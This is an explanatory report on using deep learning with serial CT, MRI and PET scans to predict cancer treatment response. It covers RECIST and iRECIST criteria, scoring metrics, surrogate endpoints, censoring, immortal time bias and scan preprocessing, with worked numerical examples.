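# Deep learning on serial scans to predict cancer treatment response, and the validation needed before clinical use

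## Treatment response, repeated scans and how predictions are scored

Deep learning on serial scans is a family of methods for predicting how a cancer patient's treatment will turn out. Serial scans are two or more scans of the same patient from different dates, usually one before treatment and others during or after it. Developers train a neural network, a kind of adjustable computer model, to predict an outcome from these scans. This outcome is called the endpoint, and examples include tumour shrinkage, progression (growth or spread of the cancer) and survival.

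Oncologists already use repeated scans to judge treatment, mostly by measuring whether tumours have shrunk or grown. Researchers hope that a neural network can find earlier or better signs in the same images. Most of the work so far uses old patient records. For immunotherapy, Cui, Piao and Zhang (2026), in *Medical imaging in immunotherapy response evaluation*, found no prospective study (one that follows patients forward from enrolment) in which changes to care based on an imaging model lengthened survival or spared patients useless treatment.

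### Why patients have repeated scans

A drug that shrinks one patient's tumour may do nothing for another patient with the same diagnosis, and both will have side effects. Oncologists therefore scan again after some weeks. They usually continue the drug if the tumour has shrunk or held steady, and switch if it has grown, provided another drug exists and the patient is fit enough for it. A poor early response can also lead them to intensify treatment. In Hodgkin lymphoma, for example, a scan after two cycles of chemotherapy may prompt a stronger regimen. An excellent response sometimes lets a patient avoid surgery, and some people whose rectal tumour vanishes after chemotherapy and radiation choose close surveillance instead.

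Three kinds of scan are used most often to track treatment response. Computed tomography (CT) builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays. It is quick, covers the chest and abdomen in one session and shows outlines sharp enough to measure. It is weaker at distinguishing living tumour from dead. *[18F]FDG PET during immunotherapy* reports that this can make a treatment look less effective than it is when a tumour dies inside without shrinking. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a magnetic field and radio waves. It separates soft tissues better than CT, so it is the usual choice for the brain and a common one for the breast and rectum.

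Positron emission tomography (PET) shows tissue activity more than anatomy. The patient receives a radioactive tracer, most often a form of sugar called FDG, which collects in tissue that uses a lot of glucose. According to Cui and colleagues, uptake often falls weeks before the tumour shrinks. Inflamed tissue also takes up FDG, so false positives are common.

### RECIST 1.1: response as a change in diameter

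Every hospital in a clinical trial needs to judge response the same way, and the standard rules for this are RECIST, now in version 1.1. Eisenhauer, Therasse and colleagues (2009) published that version in *New response evaluation criteria in solid tumours*. They considered replacing tumour size with newer measures but kept it because they judged that the evidence and standardisation for those measures were not yet good enough.

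A radiologist picks up to five "target" tumours on the first scan, at most two per organ, measures the longest diameter of each (the short axis for lymph nodes) and adds up the measurements. They follow all other tumours by eye. At each later scan, the new sum puts the patient in one of four categories, which the RECIST Working Group's *RECIST 1.1 guidelines for solid tumors* define as follows.

| Category | What happens to the target tumours |
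|---|---|
| Complete response | All disappear |
| Partial response | The sum falls at least 30% below its value on the first scan |
| Progressive disease | The sum rises at least 20%, and at least 5 mm, above its smallest value so far |
| Stable disease | Neither enough shrinkage for a response nor enough growth for progression |

A new tumour also counts as progression, regardless of how the sum changes. The 5 mm minimum increase is required because a change of a few millimetres in a very small tumour may be measurement error, as ecancer's *Revision of guidelines for measuring tumour size and progression* explains. A sum that goes from 20 to 24 mm has grown by 20%, but the 4 mm increase is too small to qualify.

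Shrinkage is measured from the sum of tumour diameters before treatment, while growth is measured from the smallest sum recorded. For example, a patient's diameters might add up to 100 mm before treatment, 72 mm at the second scan and 88 mm at the third. The fall to 72 mm is 28%, just short of a partial response, so the patient has stable disease at the second scan. At the third, the sum is still 12% below where it started, but it has risen 16 mm, or 22%, from its lowest point, so the patient has progressive disease.

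Small changes in the sums can also change the category when a patient is near a threshold. If the second sum had been 70 mm, the same patient would have been a partial responder. If the third had been 86 mm, with the second still at 72 mm, the disease would have been stable. The labels used to train a network include borderline cases like these.

Changes in diameter also understate changes in tumour volume. A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its diameter, so a 30% fall in diameter leaves 0.7³ = 0.343 of the volume, a fall of about 66%. A 20% rise in diameter is a 73% rise in volume. Real tumours are rarely spheres, and an irregular one can lose a lot of tissue while its longest diameter barely changes.

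The RECIST Working Group considers a scan every six to eight weeks reasonable in mid-stage trials of drugs whose benefit is not yet known. In ordinary care, the first follow-up scan can come later. *Real-world response assessment of immune checkpoint inhibition* (Nelles, Gräf and colleagues, 2024) examined a Cologne cohort of 252 patients with melanoma or lung cancer, whose first follow-up scan came on average 110 days after the initial one. According to the working group's *Projects & Updates* page, it typically takes 6–12 weeks to assess response by RECIST, and the group is considering whether tumour DNA in the blood could show response earlier.

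### Pseudoprogression and the confirming scan

Tumours can appear to grow even when immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that block signals restraining the patient's T cells, are working. In this effect, called pseudoprogression, immune cells and fluid enlarge a tumour, or make a previously invisible one show up on a scan, before it shrinks. RECIST 1.1 classifies this as progression, so a doctor who relies on that classification may withdraw a drug that is working.

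The working group responded with *iRECIST* (Seymour, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2017), a variant for immunotherapy trials. It keeps the measuring rules but has the radiologist record the first sign of growth as "unconfirmed" progression. A patient who is clinically stable, with no loss of general fitness and no worsening of symptoms from the cancer, can stay on the drug until another scan four to eight weeks later. The RECIST Working Group (2025) kept that window in its December slides.

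Suppose the patient with sums of 100, 72 and 88 mm is taking a checkpoint inhibitor. The 88 mm reading is unconfirmed progression. If the next sum is 93 mm or more, the further 5 mm of growth confirms the progression, which is dated to the earlier scan. New tumours, or growth in those the radiologist follows by eye, can also confirm it. If the next sum is 68 mm, the patient has a partial response and the earlier unconfirmed progression no longer counts. Any later growth must meet the 20% threshold again and then be confirmed by another scan. If the next sum is 89 mm, the progression stays unconfirmed.

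RECIST 1.1 makes no such allowance, and it remains the main standard. Seymour and colleagues themselves recommended keeping it as the primary measure in randomised trials for drug licensing. A September 2025 review, *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors Beyond Progression in Various Solid Tumors*, found that 41 of its 50 studies defined progression by RECIST 1.1 alone.

How often RECIST 1.1 and iRECIST disagree depends on which patients are counted. *Comparison of RECIST 1.1 and iRECIST* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 11 studies with 6,210 patients and found a different date of progression in 3.9% of them. Response rates hardly differed, and the average time without progression was 0.46 months longer under iRECIST. Nelles and colleagues report a much larger number because they counted only the 143 patients who had already progressed under RECIST 1.1, of whom 48 (33.6%) never reached confirmed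 progression. Cui and colleagues overstate this result when they interpret it as one patient in three who might have lost an effective drug, because 17 patients had stopped treatment after the first progression and nobody knows what a confirming scan would have shown. A firmer figure from the same cohort is that 19 of 252 patients (7.5%) had progression as their best result under RECIST 1.1 but a better result under iRECIST.

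Cui and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that pseudoprogression occurs in about 6% of patients on checkpoint inhibitors. The rate is naturally higher among patients whose scans have already shown growth. In *Incidence and impact of pseudoprogression and mixed responses*, Caeyman, Mammone and colleagues (2026) followed 100 people with kidney cancer on a two-drug combination and counted 40 as progressing at the first CT scan. Twelve of the 40 (30%) later responded. However, 23 of the 40 had mixed responses, with some tumours growing while others shrank. Of the other 17, who had unconfirmed progression without a mixed response, three (18%) later responded. That is close to the 14 in 78 that Cui and colleagues report from a melanoma trial in which patients stayed on treatment past progression.

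So tumour growth on a scan is usually real, and the first scan does not show when it is pseudoprogression. In *Clinical and Biological Factors Associated with Pseudoprogression Under Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*, Toulet, Seegers and colleagues (2026) studied 123 patients in Angers whose doctors suspected pseudoprogression and continued the drug. Later scans showed pseudoprogression in 56 patients; the other 67 had true progression. Median survival from the time of suspicion was 39.7 months with pseudoprogression and 12.0 months with true progression, yet the two groups had similar fitness, weight and results on most blood tests at that time.

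PET may help identify pseudoprogression, but the sources disagree. Cui and colleagues treat tumour growth with steady or falling sugar uptake as a sign of pseudoprogression. Persigehl, Lennartz and Schwartz (2020), in *iRECIST*, judged that the literature did not support using PET/CT to distinguish pseudoprogression from true progression, and Toulet and colleagues still describe conventional imaging as unreliable for this.

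Waiting also carries risks. By the next assessment, 11 of the 67 Angers patients with true progression had become too ill to manage more than limited self-care, and few people in that state can tolerate another cancer drug. The median gap before the next scan was 66 days in Angers and 84 days in the kidney cancer cohort, both longer than the eight-week limit.

### Measuring a response and predicting an outcome

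Software can help with this in two different ways. The first is to measure the response already visible on the scans by outlining the tumours, adding up their diameters or volumes, and assigning the RECIST category. *Artificial Intelligence for RECIST-Based Radiologic Treatment Response Assessment in Solid Tumors* (Leszczyńska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems of this type. *Leveraging AI Enabled Tumor Assessment Tools on Radiological Images*, a 2026 white paper from the US advocacy organisation Friends of Cancer Research, considers how drug trials might use them. A radiologist can check such a tool's result on the same scan, the same day.

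The software can also predict an outcome that has not happened yet. Cui and colleagues describe one network from a study of 534 patients with operable lung cancer. It used CT scans from before and after the pre-surgical drugs to predict pathological complete response (pCR), which means the pathologist finds no invasive tumour in the tissue removed during surgery. Nobody can check that prediction until after surgery, and checking a prediction of survival may take years.

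A model that measures tumors accurately may not predict treatment response well. Even perfectly accurate measurements would have shown growth in the Angers patients with pseudoprogression, just as in the others. The rest of this report covers prediction, which requires a model that can detect something in the images beyond diameter.

### What a neural network does

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The input is a list of numbers, here the brightness of each point in a scan. The first layer multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, sets negative totals to zero (or applies a similar rule) and passes the results to the next layer. "Deep" learning means using many layers. The last layer gives a number between 0 and 1, which developers treat as the probability of the endpoint.

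The weights start out random or are copied from a network already trained on other images. During training, the computer compares the output for each patient with that patient's known outcome. It calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller, then changes the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of these changes, the outputs fit the known outcomes.

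Most networks for scans are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and applies the same few weights at every position. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1, sliding along a row of brightness values 10, 10, 10, 80, 80, gives 0, 70 and 70. The 0 means the brightness is even, and the 70s mark an edge, where it jumps. Later layers combine edges into textures and shapes. A 3 × 3 filter has only nine weights, while a unit connected to every point of a 512 × 512 CT slice would need 262,144.

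A typical network has millions of weights, but a cancer study may have only a few hundred patients. The network can fit those patients almost perfectly by memorising their quirks, and then fail on new patients. To catch this, developers divide the patients into three sets. With 500 patients, they might use 350 as the training set, to fit the weights, and 50 as the tuning set, to compare versions of the model and decide when to stop training. The remaining 100 are the test set, which developers leave untouched until the model is final and then use to calculate the score they publish. All scans of one patient belong in the same set.

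Many papers call the tuning set a "validation set", which is easily confused with external validation. External validation is a much more demanding test of the finished, unchanged model on patients from institutions that supplied no development data. Cui and colleagues warn that random splits of a single dataset overstate performance.

### Scoring the predictions

Suppose a model predicted whether cancer would progress within a year for each of ten patients in a test set. The four patients whose cancer progressed had scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The six whose cancer did not progress had scores of 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10.

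A doctor needs a cut-off to act on the scores. At a cut-off of 0.55, the model flags four patients, three of whom progress. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here three of four, or 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, here five of six, or 83%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.28 flags all four patients who progress but also three of the six who stay well, which reduces specificity to 50%. The better cut-off depends on how the harm of a missed progression compares with that of a false alarm.

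The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the model ranks patients, without using a cut-off. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Four patients who progress and six who don't make 24 pairs. Of the patients who progress, the two with scores of 0.90 and 0.80 rank above all six who don't, the one with 0.60 ranks above five, and the one with 0.30 ranks above three. The model therefore ranks 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.83.

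Toulet and colleagues tested whether the blood enzyme lactate dehydrogenase could distinguish true progression from pseudoprogression. The AUC was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.80). A patient with true progression usually had a higher level than one with pseudoprogression, but the levels overlapped far too much to tell which one an individual patient had.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.83 but make the predicted probabilities badly wrong. Calibration, a separate property, is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

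Unlike these measures, the hazard ratio takes account of when patients progress. It is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another. Suppose that three of the four flagged patients in the example progress at months 4, 6 and 8, while the fourth stays well for the full 12 months. That makes three events in 30 patient-months, or 0.10 per month. Among the six unflagged patients, one progresses at month 10 and five stay well all year, which makes one event in 70 patient-months, or 0.014 per month. The hazard ratio is therefore 7, meaning that progression happens at seven times the rate in the flagged group, not seven times sooner. This estimate rests on only four events, so its approximate 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.7 to 67. Published studies usually estimate hazard ratios with Cox regression, which compares the patients still at risk each time an event occurs.

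## Choosing the outcome and the moment of prediction

Before training a network, developers choose the endpoint it will predict and when it will make the prediction. If they choose badly, the network can reach a high AUC and still be useless to a doctor. The table shows the source of the labels (the known outcomes used in training) for four common endpoints.

| Endpoint | Source of the label | When it becomes available |
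|---|---|---|
| RECIST category | A radiologist compares tumour diameters across scans | At a follow-up scan, often 6–12 weeks into treatment |
| pCR | A pathologist examines the tissue removed at surgery | After surgery, usually months after treatment starts |
| Progression-free survival | Time from the start of treatment or of a trial to progression or death | After months or years |
| Overall survival | Time from the same starting point to death from any cause | After months, or more than a decade in some early cancers |

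### How often radiologists disagree

RECIST categories and progression dates depend on a radiologist's reading, and two readers often disagree. Goldmacher, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Setting the standard*, pooled 39 trials of treatments based on pembrolizumab, a checkpoint inhibitor. They compared assessments by doctors at the treating hospitals with those by independent central radiologists. The two groups disagreed on whether the cancer had ever progressed in 17.7% of 20,908 patients, and on whether it had a confirmed response in 12.2% of 21,520. Disagreement about progression ranged from 11.8% in melanoma to 22.8% in liver cancer. In about two-thirds of the cases where progression was disputed, the hospital doctors recorded it and the central radiologists did not. Hospital doctors also know how the patient is feeling, which can influence how they interpret a scan.

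Agreement on the date of progression is worse. Beaumont, Cantini and colleagues (2026), in *What are RECIST 1.1 progressions made of?*, studied five lung cancer trials in which two experienced central radiologists read every patient's scans. For 39.3% of the 1,718 patients, the two readers disagreed on whether or when the cancer had progressed. In about half of these disagreements, both saw progression but one reported it later, usually by one scan, which moves the label by 6 to 12 weeks in these trials. Only one reader saw progression in the other half, or about 20% of all patients, which is close to the figure from Goldmacher and colleagues.

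New tumours caused 41% of the disagreements, and changes in the summed diameters caused 33%. A third radiologist settled each disagreement. This radiologist rejected some reported increases in the sum, 15% of them because the reader had measured collapsed lung as tumour.

These errors matter less in a drug trial, which compares whole groups, than in a prediction study, which scores the model on each patient. Goldmacher and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which hospital and central readings gave very similar hazard ratios for progression-free survival. But suppose a prediction study includes 50 patients who truly progress and 50 who do not, and five in each group are mislabeled. A model that separated the true outcomes perfectly would have an AUC of only 0.90 against those labels. If the errors follow a pattern, such as doctors recording progression more readily in patients who feel ill,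 the network may also learn that pattern.

Progression-free survival also depends on the scan schedule, because the recorded date of progression is the date of the scan that first shows growth. If scans are 12 weeks apart and a tumour crosses the growth threshold one week after a scan, the label is 11 weeks late.

### Whether an early endpoint stands in for longer life

A pathologist's examination of tissue gives more direct evidence of treatment response than a scan, but definitions of pathological complete response (pCR) differ. In *Pathological complete response and long-term outcomes after neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) allowed non-invasive cancer to remain in the breast. The rectal cancer trials that Sugumar, Lie and colleagues (2025) pooled in *Pathologic Complete Response and Survival in Rectal Cancer* required that no tumour remain at all. Patients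 who never have surgery have no pCR label, so a rectal cancer study limited to surgical patients excludes some of the best responders because they chose surveillance instead.

Patients care about pCR mainly because they hope it means a longer life. A surrogate endpoint is one that researchers use in place of such a benefit. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, explain that a surrogate can predict how long individual patients live without predicting whether a treatment lengthens life. Patients who reach pCR may live longer than those who do not, even if drugs that produce more pCRs do not improve survival. Only a set of randomised trials can show whether improving the surrogate also improves survival. Each trial supplies one point on a graph of the treatment's effect on survival against its effect on the surrogate. R² is the share of the variation in survival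 effects that the surrogate effects account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Buyse and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with pCR had better event-free survival, the time until the cancer progresses or returns or the patient dies, than those without it (hazard ratio 0.44). However, the trial-level R² was 0.03, meaning that treatments' effects on pCR explained almost none of the variation in their effects on event-free survival. In lung cancer, *Pathological response in resectable non–small cell lung cancer* reports a similar advantage for individual patients, with a hazard ratio of 0.49 across 11 studies.

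Sugumar and colleagues found no trial-level link between pCR and overall survival in 25 rectal cancer trials with 11,882 patients. In one of those trials, adding chemotherapy to radiation more than tripled the odds of pCR, but the death rate was almost the same in both groups (hazard ratio 0.96).

Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why this can happen. Patients with less aggressive cancer may be more likely to reach pCR and to live long, whatever drug they take. A drug may also clear the tumour but shorten life through its side effects. Doctors may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who did not reach pCR, which narrows the gap in survival. Sugumar and colleagues add that pCR describes the original tumour and not the tiny deposits elsewhere that may later kill the patient. A network that predicts pCR accurately may therefore identify patients with a good outlook without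 showing that choosing the drug with the highest predicted chance of pCR would help them live longer.

Progression-free survival is a better surrogate in some cancers, though its reliability can change. According to Buyse and colleagues, its trial-level R² in advanced colorectal cancer was 0.98 in 10 trials from a time when patients had few options after progression. It was 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. More effective drugs after progression can weaken the link because survival then depends less on the drug under test.

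Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care has set thresholds for the trial-level correlation R, the square root of R². As *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes them, a surrogate is highly reliable if the whole 95% confidence interval for R is at or above 0.85, and invalid if the whole interval is at or below 0.70. Converting the figures from Buyse and colleagues gives these results:

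| Surrogate and final endpoint | 95% interval for R | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Progression-free for overall survival, earlier colorectal trials | 0.94 to 1.00 | Reliable |
| Progression-free for overall survival, later colorectal trials | 0.49 to 0.82 | Uncertain |
| pCR for event-free survival, breast cancer | 0 to 0.50 | Invalid |

Progression-free survival is also uncertain by this standard in patients with only a few metastases. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* found an R of 0.80 in 18 trials, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.91.

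Overall survival doesn't have to be justified as a surrogate for another outcome, and it doesn't depend on how someone interprets a scan. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Approaches to Assessment of Overall Survival in Oncology Clinical Trials* (2025), describes it as objective and easy to measure precisely. The guidance also notes that some drugs acted against tumours but had side effects that outweighed the benefit, which only the survival data revealed.

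The drawback of using survival as the outcome is that it takes a long time to measure. In early breast cancers with high levels of the protein HER2, Buyse and colleagues estimate that it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, compared with six years for 20% to relapse or die. Later treatment also affects survival. If a network uses scans from the first two months to predict death three years on, part of the outcome will depend on drugs chosen after those scans.

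### Censoring and the Cox loss

Some patients are still alive when a study ends, and others move away or stop attending. Statisticians call this censoring, because follow-up ends before the patient dies and researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long.

Developers can turn survival into a yes-or-no label at a fixed date, such as death within 12 months. The network then outputs a probability of death by that date, which a doctor can use directly. However, patients who are censored, meaning their follow-up ends while they are still alive, have no label if this happens before month 12. Suppose 100 patients start treatment and 10 die in the first six months. Another 20 leave follow-up alive at month 6, and 14 of the remaining 70 die by month 12. Dropping the 20 censored patients gives a one-year risk of 24 in 80, or 30%. Counting them as survivors gives 24 in 100, or 24%.

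The estimate improves if the 70 patients who stayed represent all 90 who were alive at month 6. Each counts as 90/70 of a patient, so their 14 deaths count as 18 and the estimated one-year risk is 28%. Developers can apply the same weights in training. A yes-or-no label still loses detail, because deaths in months 1 and 11 get the same label while deaths in months 11 and 13 get opposite ones.

Cox regression uses the times themselves. The network gives each patient a risk score r. The method assumes that a patient's death rate at any moment is a baseline rate, shared by everyone, multiplied by exp(r). Each time a patient dies, the calculation divides that patient's exp(r) by the total for everyone still at risk. Multiplying these fractions over all the deaths gives the Cox partial likelihood. Training minimises a loss, a measure of error, which here is the negative logarithm of that product:

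loss = −Σᵢ [ rᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(rⱼ) ]

Here i indexes the patients who died, and j indexes everyone still at risk when patient i died, including patient i.

In a group of four patients, Anna dies at month 4, Ben leaves follow-up at month 6, Carl dies at month 9 and Dora is alive at month 12. Their values of exp(r) are 4, 2, 3 and 1. At month 4 all four are at risk, so Anna's fraction is her value divided by the total, or 4/10. At month 9 only Carl and Dora remain, so Carl's fraction is 3/4. The partial likelihood is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, and the loss is −ln(0.30) = 1.20. Equal scores for everyone would give a partial likelihood of 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125 and a loss of 2.08, so training favours the original scores. Ben still contributes to the loss because his value is part of the total at month 4.

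The baseline rate cancels out of every fraction, so the scores rank patients but do not give probabilities. To get probabilities, developers must estimate the baseline rate separately. The sum over j should cover everyone at risk, but a computer's memory may hold only a few three-dimensional scans at once, so developers often compute the sum within small batches.

Both the Cox loss and the simple weighting above assume that censored patients have the same outlook as comparable patients who remain in follow-up. That assumption is false if patients stop attending because they have become too ill.

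### Immortal time and the landmark

A patient must live long enough to have a later scan, so having one is itself information about survival. Epidemiologists call this guaranteed period of survival "immortal time" and the error it causes "immortal time bias".

Suppose 100 patients start treatment and 30 die within a year, 15 of them before a scan due at six months. The other 85 all have the scan. A rule gives a high risk score to patients without a six-month scan and a low score to everyone else. The 30 patients who die and the 70 who survive form 2,100 pairs. The rule ranks the 15 early deaths above all 70 survivors, so 1,050 pairs are correct. The 15 later deaths tie with the survivors, and each tie counts as half a correct pair, which adds 525. The AUC is therefore 1,575/2,100 = 0.75, although the rule uses neither the images nor any other information about the tumours.

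A network can learn such a rule without its developers intending it. If blank images replace missing scans, the blanks mark the patients who died early. This risk arises with any network that accepts incomplete series, including one from a 2019 lung cancer study described later. It is a form of data leakage, in which a model receives information it would not have in actual use.

The remedy is to have the model predict at a fixed moment, called the landmark time, using only what doctors know by then about patients still at risk. In the example, the developers set the landmark at six months, exclude the 15 patients who have already died, and predict which of the other 85 will die in the next six months. All 85 have the scan, so the rule gives them the same score and its AUC falls to 0.5.

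Excluding patients who died before the landmark removes half of the deaths, and with only 15 left, any estimate of accuracy is much less certain. The model also can't help the patients who died early, who may have most needed a different treatment. A two-month landmark would include more of these patients but give the treatment less time to change the tumour. Developers can train for several landmarks, using only the scans available by each one. If the endpoint is progression, they must also exclude patients who have already progressed by the landmark.

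The problem remains if a study leaves out everyone without a second scan but still counts survival from the start of treatment. Thompson, Whiting and colleagues (2026), in *Early Longitudinal Changes in Radiomic Tumor Heterogeneity Predict Progression-Free Survival*, studied lung cancer patients with CT scans before treatment and two months into it. They used radiomics (measurements of texture and shape calculated by fixed formulas) rather than a deep network. Of 120 patients in the original trial, 23 had all the necessary data. Progression-free survival in these 23 ranged from 0.3 to 45.5 months, so at least one patient had progressed well before the second scan, which was used to predict progression.

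Thompson and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a two-month landmark, which left 17 patients. They measured accuracy with the C-index, which adapts the AUC to survival times by measuring the share of comparable patient pairs in which the patient with the higher risk score has the event first. For the model that combined radiomics with clinical data, the C-index fell from 0.718 to 0.639 for progression-free survival, and from 0.648 to 0.529 for overall survival, which is barely better than guessing. Both falls are in the direction immortal time bias would produce, but with so few patients they could also be due to chance.

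*Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* cites a review of studies that used US national cancer data. Nearly 40% of those at risk of this bias did not adjust for it. The paper advises choosing the landmark time for its clinical significance, since no single time suits every study.

A landmark makes a prediction fair, but it does not show what caused the outcome. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* reports that excluding the immortal period from follow-up does not fully remove the bias in estimates of an exposure's effect. The patients who reach the landmark are a selected group. That selection is acceptable for a model that doctors will use only at that point, but not for a claim that something done earlier helped patients live longer.

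### Scans ordered because a doctor is worried

The date of a scan can also predict the outcome, which statisticians call informative timing. A patient with new pain may have a scan at five weeks, while one who feels well waits until the planned scan at twelve. A network that receives the dates, or only the number of scans, can learn to associate early scans with worse outcomes.

Suppose 30 of 100 patients progress within a year and 70 do not. Doctors order an early scan for 12 of the 30 and for 8 of the 70. A rule that predicts progression whenever a patient had an early scan has an AUC of 0.64. Early scans are predictive here because they reflect the doctors' concern, so the rule adds nothing to what the doctors already knew. The association would disappear at a hospital that scans everyone on the same dates.

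A landmark does not solve the problem of informative scan timing, because two patients who are both alive at three months may have had different numbers of scans by then. Developers can check for this problem by training a simple model on the scan dates alone. If that model predicts nearly as well as the network, the images may be adding little. Scan timing also affects the labels, since doctors who scan a patient sooner find progression sooner.

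Drug trials limit the problem by fixing the schedule in advance. Studies based on routine hospital records, which supply much of the data for serial models, are more prone to it.

### Hyperprogression needs three scans

Some tumours appear to grow faster after a patient starts a checkpoint inhibitor, which doctors call hyperprogression. Unlike ordinary progression, hyperprogression requires growth to accelerate, so identifying it means comparing growth rates before and during treatment. This comparison requires three scans: one from some weeks before treatment, one just before the first dose and one during treatment.

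Cui and colleagues give the usual formula for the tumour growth rate, the percentage increase in volume per month:

growth rate = 100 × [exp(3 × ln(S₂/S₁) / t) − 1]

S₁ and S₂ are the summed diameters on two scans, and t is the number of months between them. The 3 converts growth in diameter to growth in volume. *Hyperprogression under Immunotherapy* explains that the method treats the sum as the diameter of a single sphere, which is a crude approximation for a patient with several tumours.

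Suppose a patient's sum rises from 50 to 55 mm in the two months before treatment and from 55 to 72 mm in the first two months on the drug.

- Before treatment: 100 × [exp(3 × ln(55/50) / 2) − 1] = 15.4% per month
- During treatment: 100 × [exp(3 × ln(72/55) / 2) − 1] = 49.8% per month

A common definition of hyperprogression requires RECIST progression and at least a doubling of the growth rate. This patient meets both conditions, because the sum of target lesion diameters has grown by 17 mm, or 31%, since treatment began, and the growth rate has risen by a factor of 3.2.

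If the first scan had shown 42 mm instead of 50, the tumour would have been growing at about 50% per month all along, and the patient would have ordinary progression. The two later scans are identical in both cases. Cui and colleagues argue that a model trained on labels from those two scans alone can learn to recognise fast growth but not acceleration. They therefore regard the output of such a model as an estimate of risk, not a diagnosis of hyperprogression.

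Small measurement errors have a large effect because the middle scan is used to calculate both rates. If the radiologist measures 53 mm instead of 55, the rate before treatment falls to 9.1% and the rate during treatment rises to 58.3%, which doubles the ratio from 3.2 to 6.4.

The definition matters just as much. In *Hyperprogressive Disease in Patients With Advanced Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer*, Ferrara, Mezquita and colleagues (2018) counted disease as hyperprogressive only if the tumour growth rate rose by more than 50 percentage points per month. The patient in the example met the doubling rule but would not meet this one, because the growth rate rose by only 34 points. A ratio of growth rates also makes little sense if the tumour was not growing before treatment, as with the measured tumours in 75 of their 406 patients.

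Park, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Definition, Incidence, and Challenges for Assessment of Hyperprogressive Disease During Cancer Treatment*, reviewed 24 studies and found rates of hyperprogression from 5.9% to 43.1%. Differences between patients could explain some of that range, but using different definitions can produce a wide range on its own. *Advances in Hyperprogressive Disease in Patients with Advanced Non-small Cell Lung Cancer* describes a study that applied five definitions to the same 169 patients and obtained rates from 5.7% to 31.7%.

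Missing scans may also hide some of the worst cases. At one hospital, Ferrara and colleagues could not calculate growth rates for 76 of 249 patients. Thirty-three of the 249 had worsened or died before their first scan on treatment, and some of them may have had the fastest-growing tumours. Among the patients the researchers could assess, median survival in a six-week landmark analysis was 3.4 months for those with hyperprogression by then and 6.2 months for others with progression. With an eight-week landmark, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

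## Making scans from different dates and machines comparable

In the hyperprogression example, a 2 mm measurement error doubled the ratio of growth rates. Scans of the same patient also differ because of the machine, its settings and the patient's position. Developers try to remove these differences before training, in steps called preprocessing, but each step can also create a false change or hide a real one.

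### Choosing the images

A CT visit usually adds several sets of images, called series, to the hospital archive. Radiographers may scan more than once after injecting contrast, an iodine-based dye that brightens blood vessels and tissue with a rich blood supply. The arterial phase comes about half a minute after the injection, and the portal venous phase about 40 seconds after that. Some liver tumours are bright in the arterial phase but blend into the liver in the portal venous phase. If a developer pairs an arterial scan from before treatment with a portal venous scan from after it, such a tumour can seem to have faded even if it hasn't changed.

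The scanner's computer can also turn the same raw data into sharp or smooth images, with thin or thick slices. This step, called reconstruction, affects PET as well. In *A Guide to ComBat Harmonization of Imaging Biomarkers in Multicenter Studies*, Orlhac, Eertink and colleagues (2022) compared two standard reconstructions of 49 tumours in 15 lymphoma patients and found that peak tracer uptake differed systematically between them.

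Strict selection rules reduce these differences. Cousin, Louis and colleagues (2023), in *Radiomics and Delta-Radiomics Signatures to Predict Response and Survival*, studied lung cancer patients at two Belgian hospitals. They outlined chest tumours on arterial images and abdominal tumours on portal venous images, used one type of reconstruction, and excluded patients whose first scan had slices thicker than 3 mm. Even so, the scanners came from three manufacturers and ran at X-ray tube voltages from 80 to 130 kilovolts, and voltage affects how bright the contrast dye looks.

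### Voxel size and brightness

A scan is a grid of voxels, small boxes that each hold one brightness value. A patient's voxels might be 5 mm deep at one visit and 1 mm deep at the next. A convolutional filter covers a fixed number of voxels, so it would span five times as much tissue on the first scan. Developers therefore resample the scans, which means estimating the brightness values on a new grid with the same spacing in millimetres. A 4 mm lung nodule looks fainter in a 5 mm slice because its brightness is averaged with that of the air around it, and resampling the slice to 1 mm cannot restore the lost detail.

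CT brightness has a physical scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. MRI has no such scale, so the same tissue can have very different values on two machines. A common remedy is to normalise the scan by subtracting the average brightness and dividing by the standard deviation (a measure of spread). The result depends on which voxels are used to calculate these two numbers. Suppose three voxels in a brain tumour fall from 100, 120 and 140 to 50, 70 and 90 during treatment. If developers normalise within the tumour, both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the change disappears. Normalising over the whole brain would preserve most of it.

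### Aligning the scans

Registration lines up two scans so that the same position shows the same anatomy. Rigid registration only shifts and rotates an image, so sizes don't change. It suits the head, but it works less well for the chest and abdomen, which change shape with breathing. Deformable registration stretches and squeezes one image locally until it matches the other.

Deformable registration can remove the change the network is meant to detect. If a tumour shrinks from 30 to 21 mm in diameter, a registration that matched the later scan perfectly to the earlier one would enlarge the smaller tumour to 2.9 times its volume, and both scans given to the network would show a 30 mm tumour.

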